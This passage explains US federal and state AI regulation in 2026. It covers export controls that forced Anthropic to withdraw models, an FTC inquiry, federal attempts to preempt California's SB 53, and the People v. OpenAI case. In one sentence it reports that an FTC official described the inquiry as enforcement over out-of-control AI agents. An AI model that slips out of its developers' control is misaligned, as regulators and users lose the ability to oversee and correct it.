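In 2026, the federal government used stronger powers than any in SB 53. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This amounted to a suspension, a sanction that California's pyramid lacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an industry-wide inquiry. IT之家 reports that an FTC official called this the first formal American enforcement action over out-of-control AI agents, although Alabama had already issued its subpoena. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that companies were meanwhile starting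 to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

The federal government could also weaken California's powers through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Congress dropped that July. A similar proposal for the annual defence bill followed in the autumn. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, asked whether state AI laws were obstructing telephone services. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the commission had no authority over information services such as AI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in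 court, though such an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. If Congress passes one, its wording will determine which California laws still apply to AI developers. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI would threaten SB 53 but might leave the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law in force, because they apply to every business. *People v. OpenAI* could then probably continue, but developers would no longer have to publish their frameworks under California law, so prosecutors would have fewer written promises to compare with the developers' conduct. A broader ban could also stop Republican attorneys general from using their own states' consumer laws against OpenAI, so some of them might oppose it.
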